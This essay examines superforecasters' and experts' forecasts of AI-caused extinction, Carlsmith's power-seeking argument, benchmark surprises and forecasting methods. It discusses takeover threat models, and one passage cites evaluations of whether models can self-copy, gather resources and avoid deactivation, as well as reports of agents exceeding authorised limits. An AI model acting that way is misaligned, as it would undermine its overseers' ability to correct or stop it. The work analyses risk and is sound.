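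The medians also hide large differences between individuals. Two of the superforecasters who reviewed the report in September 2022 gave an overall risk of 0.1%. One put the chance of building such systems by 2070 at 5%. Raising that to 100% and changing nothing else would increase the product of their six estimates from about 0.1% to 2.4%. The other put it at 90%, so raising it to 100% would barely change the product. But this person gave a 1% chance that failures would grow into a permanent loss of power, and raising that to Carlsmith's 40% would increase the product from 0.05% to 2%. Evidence that AI was arriving early should therefore have raised the first person's forecast much more than the second's.

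The overall estimates of those 21 people ranged from practically zero to 15%. Among the ten AI experts, the median was about 0.15%, but three gave 5% or more. Specialist knowledge doesn't seem to have made the typical superforecaster more worried.

Good Judgment also asked superforecasters when AGI would arrive and what it would lead to. Their final median forecasts were 12% for AGI by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. If AGI arrived by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that people would lose control of it and that this would cause extinction or drastically reduce humanity's potential by 2200. The XPT median for extinction by 2200 on a similar assumption was 3%. The 6% figure also includes outcomes other than extinction, so the two are broadly consistent. Both imply a more than 90% chance of avoiding disaster after early AGI.

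### Whether multiplying premises makes estimates too low

Some critics think an argument with six premises is bound to produce a number that is too low, a mistake they call the multiple-stage fallacy. Multiplying the probabilities is correct, but people often estimate them without properly assuming that the earlier premises are true.

One reason is that people find it hard to imagine the earlier premises being true. By the fifth premise, a forecaster has to picture a world where companies badly want to deploy AI, safe AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI, and some systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. Someone who instead pictures today's governments dealing with today's AI will underestimate the chance that things get worse.

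People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities, and these small errors compound. If six premises each deserve 98%, the chance that all of them hold is 89%. A forecaster who gives each premise 90% because it sounds more modest will get 53%. A list of premises also covers only one route to disaster. AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false, for example if somebody deployed a system that looked unattractive.

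Soares, who reviewed Carlsmith's report before the superforecasters did, shares the concerned group's view that survival needs many successes. Another reviewer compared the problem to a board game, where a good player looks for positions from which victory is likely. This reviewer thinks that people who focus only on avoiding catastrophe tend to forget how many developers there will be. If 20 developers each have a 99% chance of never releasing a dangerous system, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that none of them releases one is 82%.

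Carlsmith agreed that reaching a state where nobody deploys such systems was important. But he thought estimating the chance of a good future in general would involve too many other questions, such as whether people would misuse safe AI or whether an unrelated disaster would happen first.

In its survey, Good Judgment explained the possible bias to its superforecasters and asked whether their overall probability of catastrophe differed from the product of their answers. In May 2023, the group's median overall estimate was 1%, almost five times the 0.21% from multiplying its medians. That looks like the bias the critics described, but in September 2022 the median overall estimate was 0.3%, lower than the product of the medians, which was about 0.9%. Multiplying medians from different people can produce a gap in either direction, so neither comparison reliably measures the bias.

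The superforecasters' best reply is that their 1% is only a fifth of Carlsmith's estimate, though he used the same six steps. The fallacy also can't fully explain low forecasts elsewhere, because in the XPT and the 2023 project FRI asked for the final probability directly, and superforecasters still gave a few tenths of one percent or less. Some of them may have multiplied steps in their heads, but the question format didn't require it.

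### How much each argument matters

Rough estimates from the superforecasters' conditional forecasts can replace the invented factors of 5.5. Early AGI multiplies the starting risk of 0.225% by about 4.4. If the danger after AGI develops faster than they expected, the risk could triple again. If every catastrophe left no survivors, it would rise by a further factor of at most about 5.6. If all three arguments fail and the factors apply in full, the risk of extinction by 2100 would be about 17%.

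This is a crude upper estimate because it combines medians from different questions and takes the most extreme case for survivors. But it has the same order of magnitude as the 10% that the skeptical superforecasters gave for four alarming events together. Their forecasts are low because several moderate reasons for optimism multiply together. Without those reasons, their forecasts would be much closer to the concerned group's.

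If each of the three arguments has an independent 10% chance of being flawed, these factors raise the forecast from 0.225% to about 0.53%. The original forecast already allows for early AGI, so it is more reasonable to correct only for the other two arguments, which gives about 0.39%. If all three arguments instead depend on one premise with a 10% chance of being false, the total is about 1.9%.

The most likely shared premise is that AI and its effects develop slowly, because if they develop faster, all three arguments or the response to failures would be weakened at once. The surveys tested this premise least. None of the 15 events in the main ratings by McCaslin and colleagues is a sudden jump in AI's abilities, and Carlsmith doesn't list the speed of progress as a separate premise. A superforecaster asked to assume such a jump might still give 1%, or might give 20%.

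| Argument | Evidence that the low number depends on it | Forecasters' own risk if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI will come late | Moderate in the XPT, where early AGI raised the forecast 4.4-fold. Weak for the 2023 skeptics, who expected powerful AI by 2100 | 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 |
| Some people would survive | Moderate. The XPT extinction median is 18% of the catastrophe median | Not asked. At most about 2.1% by 2100, if every AI catastrophe killed everyone |
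| Safe AI will be fairly easy to build | Weak. Good Judgment's superforecasters were more pessimistic about this than Carlsmith | Not asked alone. High AI spending with poor safety and little political attention raised forecasts 1.3-fold |
| People will stop a failing AI before it takes over | Strong. This is the premise on which Good Judgment's superforecasters differed most from Carlsmith | Not asked alone. Carlsmith's figure would raise their product from 0.21% to 1.7% |
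| AI and its effects will develop slowly | Possibly strong, because the arguments about arrival and response both rely on it | Not asked |

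## How often the forecasters and their arguments have been wrong

The superforecasters' low forecasts probably depend on AI developing slowly, and events have since tested part of that assumption. By mid-2025, about three years after the XPT began, FRI knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Those 38 covered AI progress, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Nobody can score the extinction forecasts this way, so their reliability has to be judged from how the participants produced them and how well people handle very small probabilities in general.

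### The AI results

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. The Forecasting Research Institute compared their forecasts with AI systems' results on four tests. MATH has competition mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text. The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results.

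| Test | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Even good forecasters sometimes give low probabilities to things that happen. The same rapid improvement in language models probably caused all four results, so it is safer to treat them as one surprise, which the experts thought about three times as likely as the superforecasters did. If the results had been unrelated, the chance of all four would have been about one in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and one in 500 on the experts', which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

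Even one surprise can matter to the forecast. Suppose someone gave a 10% chance that AI and its effects would develop much faster than the superforecasters expected, and thinks these results were three times as likely in that case. The odds of fast development rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25%. The earlier calculation with a shared premise used a 0.225% risk of extinction if development is slow and 17% if it isn't. Raising the chance that the premise is false from 10% to 25% raises the total risk from about 1.9% to about 4.4%.

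That increase is probably too large. The 17% was a crude upper estimate. The test results are evidence about AI's abilities, while the premise also covers how quickly AI spreads through the economy and gains physical power. A skeptic who expects the spread of AI to be the slow part can reasonably make a smaller increase. But a 10% chance that superforecasters are wrong about pace now looks low.

They also underestimated spending. Alexander noted on Astral Codex Ten in 2023 that their median forecast for the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, while GPT-4 had cost $63 million to train, according to a leak. He also quoted FRI's finding that superforecasters and experts hardly differed in their forecasts for MATH, MMLU and QuALITY in 2030. The superforecasters seem to have expected about the same progress on these tests as the experts did, but later.

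### Accuracy on the other questions

The superforecasters don't always expect too little change. Both they and the experts overestimated progress in two climate technologies, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

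Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts did far better than educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile.

Individual forecasters did not beat two very simple rules, however. One rule assumed that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. The participants' median forecast may have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend. This gives some support to the skeptics' view that the world usually changes slowly. FRI attributes the result to the many questions about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. But on the AI tests, a forecaster who assumed no change would have missed large improvements, so the no-change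 rule failed on the subject that matters most for AI risk, even though it worked well on average.

FRI also checked whether participants with more accurate short-run forecasts differed in their views of long-run risk. It divided all the participants into four groups by their short-run scores and compared the groups' forecasts for 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So the short-run scores are almost no help in choosing between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%.

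A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT results looked at forecasters Alexander had singled out for their results in his forecasting contests, including the team Samotsvety, the website Metaculus and possibly the forecaster Peter Wildeford. All three gave higher AI risk estimates than the average superforecaster. The commenter warned that the sample is tiny and that the forecasters' social circles may explain the pattern. The pattern still counts against the idea that forecasting skill alone leads people to an estimate below 1%.

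### Why the results say little about survival

AI passed several difficult tests sooner than most participants thought likely. This counts against the late-arrival argument, which depends on how quickly AI gains mental skills. Anyone who believed AGI would arrive late should have expected slower progress on these tests. The results don't prove that AGI will come soon, though, because the tests cover a small part of what people can do.

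To cause human extinction, an AI that can win a mathematics medal would still need a way to reach people on remote islands and a reason to kill them. None of the 38 questions tested whether an AI would have either, or whether governments would stop a dangerous system in time. Someone could give up the argument that AGI will arrive late and still keep a low forecast, and the superforecasters' own forecasts stayed low when FRI told them to assume early AGI.

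Faster progress also leaves legislators and safety researchers less time to prepare, but the test scores can't show whether they would have used it.

### How superforecasters have changed their dates

FRI now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public regularly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May 2026. Its definition of AGI is demanding:

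- a commercially available system outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks;
- running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The superforecasters and the experts both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming it happens, the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. In 2022, according to Hadshar, the superforecasters' median for "advanced AI" had been 2060 and the experts' 2046. The two surveys used different definitions and panels, so the superforecasters' forecast didn't move by exactly 13 years. But the new definition is harder to satisfy than the four tests of 2022, and the superforecasters no longer expect AGI later than the experts do.

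This change can go into the earlier calculation about early AGI. An 80% chance of AGI this century, with half of it falling by 2047, implies roughly a 40% chance by that year. The 2022 superforecasters had given 13% by 2070. Using 40% instead, and keeping their own risk estimates of 1% with AGI by 2070 and 0.11% without it, gives

0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 0.11% ≈ 0.47%,

about twice their original 0.225%. The 40% leaves out any chance of AGI between 2047 and 2070, which makes the result too low. On the other hand, the 2022 definition required AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or change the world as much, and the 2026 definition covers only non-physical work.

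The superforecasters also raised their estimate of AI's impact between 2025 and 2026. FRI asked the panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans a 10. Among people who answered in both years, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. In 2026 the superforecasters gave an 8.5% chance that AI would reach level 10.

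The superforecasters may still be underestimating AI's abilities. One survey question used METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. At an 80% success rate, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The forecast could still turn out right, but most of the predicted increase had already happened with more than seven months left.

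FRI's summary of the 2026 survey gives no new forecast of extinction, so it doesn't show whether earlier dates for AGI have made superforecasters more worried about extinction. About 70% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with about 58% of the experts. After the release of GPT-4, FRI asked a few XPT participants whether they wanted to change their forecasts, and according to Alexander they mostly didn't. He had expected this, because most participants already thought AGI would arrive by 2100 and disagreed about what it would do.

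Asking forecasters how quickly AI might speed up its own development would be more useful here than asking for another AGI date. METR (2025) reported a pilot survey, run with FRI, that asked eight experts and ten superforecasters about faster AI progress and its effects on society in several hypothetical scenarios. The survey can reveal where people disagree, but its sample is too small to establish what superforecasters in general would say about extinction if AI's abilities suddenly jumped.

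### What the 2030 questions could settle

The next set of XPT questions will resolve in 2030. For one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1 if he doesn't.

Much the same applies to the best crux from the 2023 project, which is whether evaluators will find that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The concerned group put the chance of this at 25% and the skeptics put it at 1%, so a positive finding would favour the concerned group by 25 to 1, while no finding would favour the skeptics by about 1.3 to 1. Reports in 2026 of AI agents exceeding their authorised limits bear on this question, but an escape from a test environment isn't by itself a finding that a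 model has all three abilities.

This lopsidedness comes from how confident the low forecasts are. Forecasters who give an alarming event a 1% chance get little credit when it doesn't happen, because most of their opponents also thought it unlikely. Four more uneventful years would do little to confirm the low forecasters' view of AI's abilities.

### Predicting what other forecasters will say

FRI used reciprocal scoring to score forecasts without waiting until 2100. Organisers divide skilled forecasters at random into teams, and each team tries to predict the other's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if each team expects the other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for both to choose. The idea goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who imagined a beauty contest in which people win by guessing which face the other judges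 will pick.

Experimental evidence supports the method. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned one group of forecasters to predict other forecasters' answers and another to predict outcomes that could be checked. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group. The method can therefore produce good forecasts even when the organisers don't know the answer in advance.

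But the same incentives can reward a shared mistake. If each team expects the other to say 0.1%, each does best by saying 0.1%, whether the true risk is 0.01% or 10%. The method works only if each team believes the other is trying to find the truth, so Karger and colleagues discuss rules to discourage collusion and lazy guessing in their 2022 plan for tournaments on existential risk. They also warn that agreement between teams is "no guarantee of truth", since the teams may share misconceptions. No one knows how quickly the method loses accuracy as the forecasts reach further into the future.

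In the XPT, the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. People who simply assume that others agree with them will also predict well if they hold the most common view, so a defender of the low forecasts can't infer from this result alone that these participants had listened carefully to everyone else and judged the arguments well. Suppose nine people in a group of ten put AI extinction at 0.2%, one puts it at 10%, and each expects the group's median to match their own forecast. The nine will be exactly right about the median and the tenth will be 50 times too high, whatever the actual risk is.

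So the best scorers' lower forecasts are weak evidence that the risk is low. They would be better evidence if FRI could show that the same people also did unusually well on questions about rare events with known outcomes.

### How much thought went into the forecasts

Some participants thought the tournament gave them too little chance to think carefully about AI. One wrote in a comment on FRI's announcement that a single pandemic forecast took about 90 minutes and that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten most of their reasoning. This participant also thought many other people's notes seemed hastily written, and gradually lost motivation, partly because the team consisted of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another kept wanting to set up calls because they found comment threads a poor way to explore complicated disagreements.

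McCluskey, the superforecaster who thought AI was underhyped, complained that participants had to spread themselves across 59 questions. (FRI's figure of 172 probably counts different dates and parts of a question separately.) The organisers asked people to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would have preferred to discuss when AGI would become dangerous and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman abilities. Those questions are close to the premise about pace that several of the skeptical arguments rely on.

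Other evidence suggests that the participants worked harder than these complaints imply. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, they typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. Someone who spent 48 hours could give about 49 minutes to each of 59 questions, or a little over three hours to each of 15. Three hours is enough for a considered judgement on many subjects, but it is not much for someone new to the arguments about AI.

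Lack of time still can't be the main reason for the low forecasts, because the skeptics in the 2023 project had much longer to think about AI and ended with almost the same median. The complaints cast more doubt on the XPT's 0.38% than on the skeptics' 0.12%.

### How the form of a question changes the answer

A change of format sharply lowered the forecasts of AI extinction in the Forecasting Research Institute's public survey, which is a reason to be wary of taking any very small probability literally. The public's median forecast for extinction from all causes fell just as sharply, from 5% to one in 15 million, when FRI gave examples of rare events and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". Williams, who wrote about the tournament with FRI, describes the respondents as college graduates, largely from the United Kingdom and the United States.

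FRI changed both the form of the answer and the examples, which ranged from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Readers of the announcement suggested separating the two effects by showing one group the rare examples as percentages and another group only common events as odds. Without such a test, nobody knows whether thinking in odds made people more careful or the rare examples pulled their answers too low.

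Even a much smaller effect on superforecasters would be large compared with many of the corrections for flawed arguments. If asking for odds halved the skeptics' 0.12%, the result would be 0.06%, while allowing for a 10% chance that their argument is flawed, and a 1% risk if it is, would raise the forecast only to 0.21%. A tenfold effect would reduce the XPT's 0.38% to 0.038%.

Unlike most doubts about the low forecasts, this one could mean they are too high. It also applies to the experts, since FRI asked both groups for percentages. If the experts' answers were more sensitive to the form of the question than the superforecasters' answers, the gap between the groups would shrink.

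In the XPT, people who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for nuclear war and biological threats, which is another sign that the forecasts partly reflect something other than arguments about AI. The pattern could come from a reasonable general belief, such as that governments handle emergencies badly. But some people may also be more willing than others to write down a very small number. To the extent that this willingness explains the gap between 0.38% and 3%, better arguments about AI would not close it.

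### Taleb's objection and Tetlock's reply

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, whose book *The Black Swan* is about rare events with enormous effects, argues that forecasting tournaments are unsuitable for studying such events. In their reply, *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers report that he and his co-authors called superforecasting a "masquerade" and recommended extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large events. When one disaster can do more damage than thousands of ordinary events combined, a good record of forecasting the ordinary ones may matter very little. The reply includes the example that being 10% more accurate about next year's global temperature doesn't help someone who misses a one in 10,000 chance of a sudden three-degree rise.

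Tetlock and his co-authors answer that they never designed the programme to measure the risk of extreme disasters. An American intelligence research agency wanted better answers to questions that would soon resolve, so that forecasters could learn from the results. The organisers chose questions about events that specialists considered between 10% and 90% likely, such as whether the Assad government in Syria would collapse in 2013. Over more than 400 questions, the programme's error scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors. This is strong evidence of skill, but only at forecasting events at least 26 times as likely as the XPT's figure for AI extinction.

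In their reply, Tetlock and his co-authors accept that there are good statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer. They add that neither they nor their critics know how rare an event has to be before the benefit disappears, because nobody has tested it.

They also show how much a superforecaster's advantage depends on what a government wants. Their hypothetical figures, based on earlier studies, compare the share of real threats that people catch with the share of harmless cases they flag as threats.

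| Real threats caught | Superforecasters' false alarms | Ordinary forecasters' false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

If missing half the threats is acceptable, superforecasters raise roughly half as many false alarms as the comparison group. But a government worried about extinction would want to miss almost nothing, and to catch 99% of threats, both groups would have to raise the alarm nearly all the time. These figures are for fairly common events, so the superforecasters' advantage could be even smaller for rare ones.

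Another difficulty is that the Brier score, the usual way of scoring forecasts, barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 0.1% considers an event 1,000 times as likely as one who says 0.0001%. If the event happens, they score 0.998 and 0.999998, and if it doesn't, both score almost exactly zero.

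A good Brier score is little evidence that someone can tell such small probabilities apart, yet the final forecasts of the 2023 skeptics ranged from 0.0001% to 2%. For rare disasters, Tetlock and his co-authors suggest a logarithmic score, which gives a forecaster a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability they gave to what happened. If the event occurred, the penalty would be 6.9 for a forecast of 0.1% and 13.8 for a forecast of 0.0001%. This score penalises excessive confidence much more heavily than the Brier score does, but people still have to wait for rare events to occur before they can learn much from it.

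The reply also criticises Taleb's alternative, which is to take strong precautions against risks to whole systems. Taleb and his co-authors accept that some claims about risk are frivolous, but Tetlock and his co-authors argue that nobody can separate these from the serious ones without judging how likely they are. Otherwise anyone with a frightening story could block a technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. A universal minimum probability has the same problem. The evidence that forecasters are skilled at judging small probabilities is weak, which is a reason to use wide ranges, but governments still have to compare dangers.

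Researchers could test this skill by collecting forecasts of many unrelated rare events whose outcomes will soon be known. Suppose a superforecaster gives each of 100 such events a 0.38% chance. If that is right, there is about a 68% chance that none of them will happen. If the true probability of each is 3%, the chance is only about 5%, so seeing none happen would favour the lower figure by about 14 to 1. Telling 0.12% from 0.38% with similar confidence would take about 1,000 events. Most of the events would also have precedents, as accidents and sudden political changes do, and a forecaster who predicted those well could still be wrong about a technology that nobody has built.
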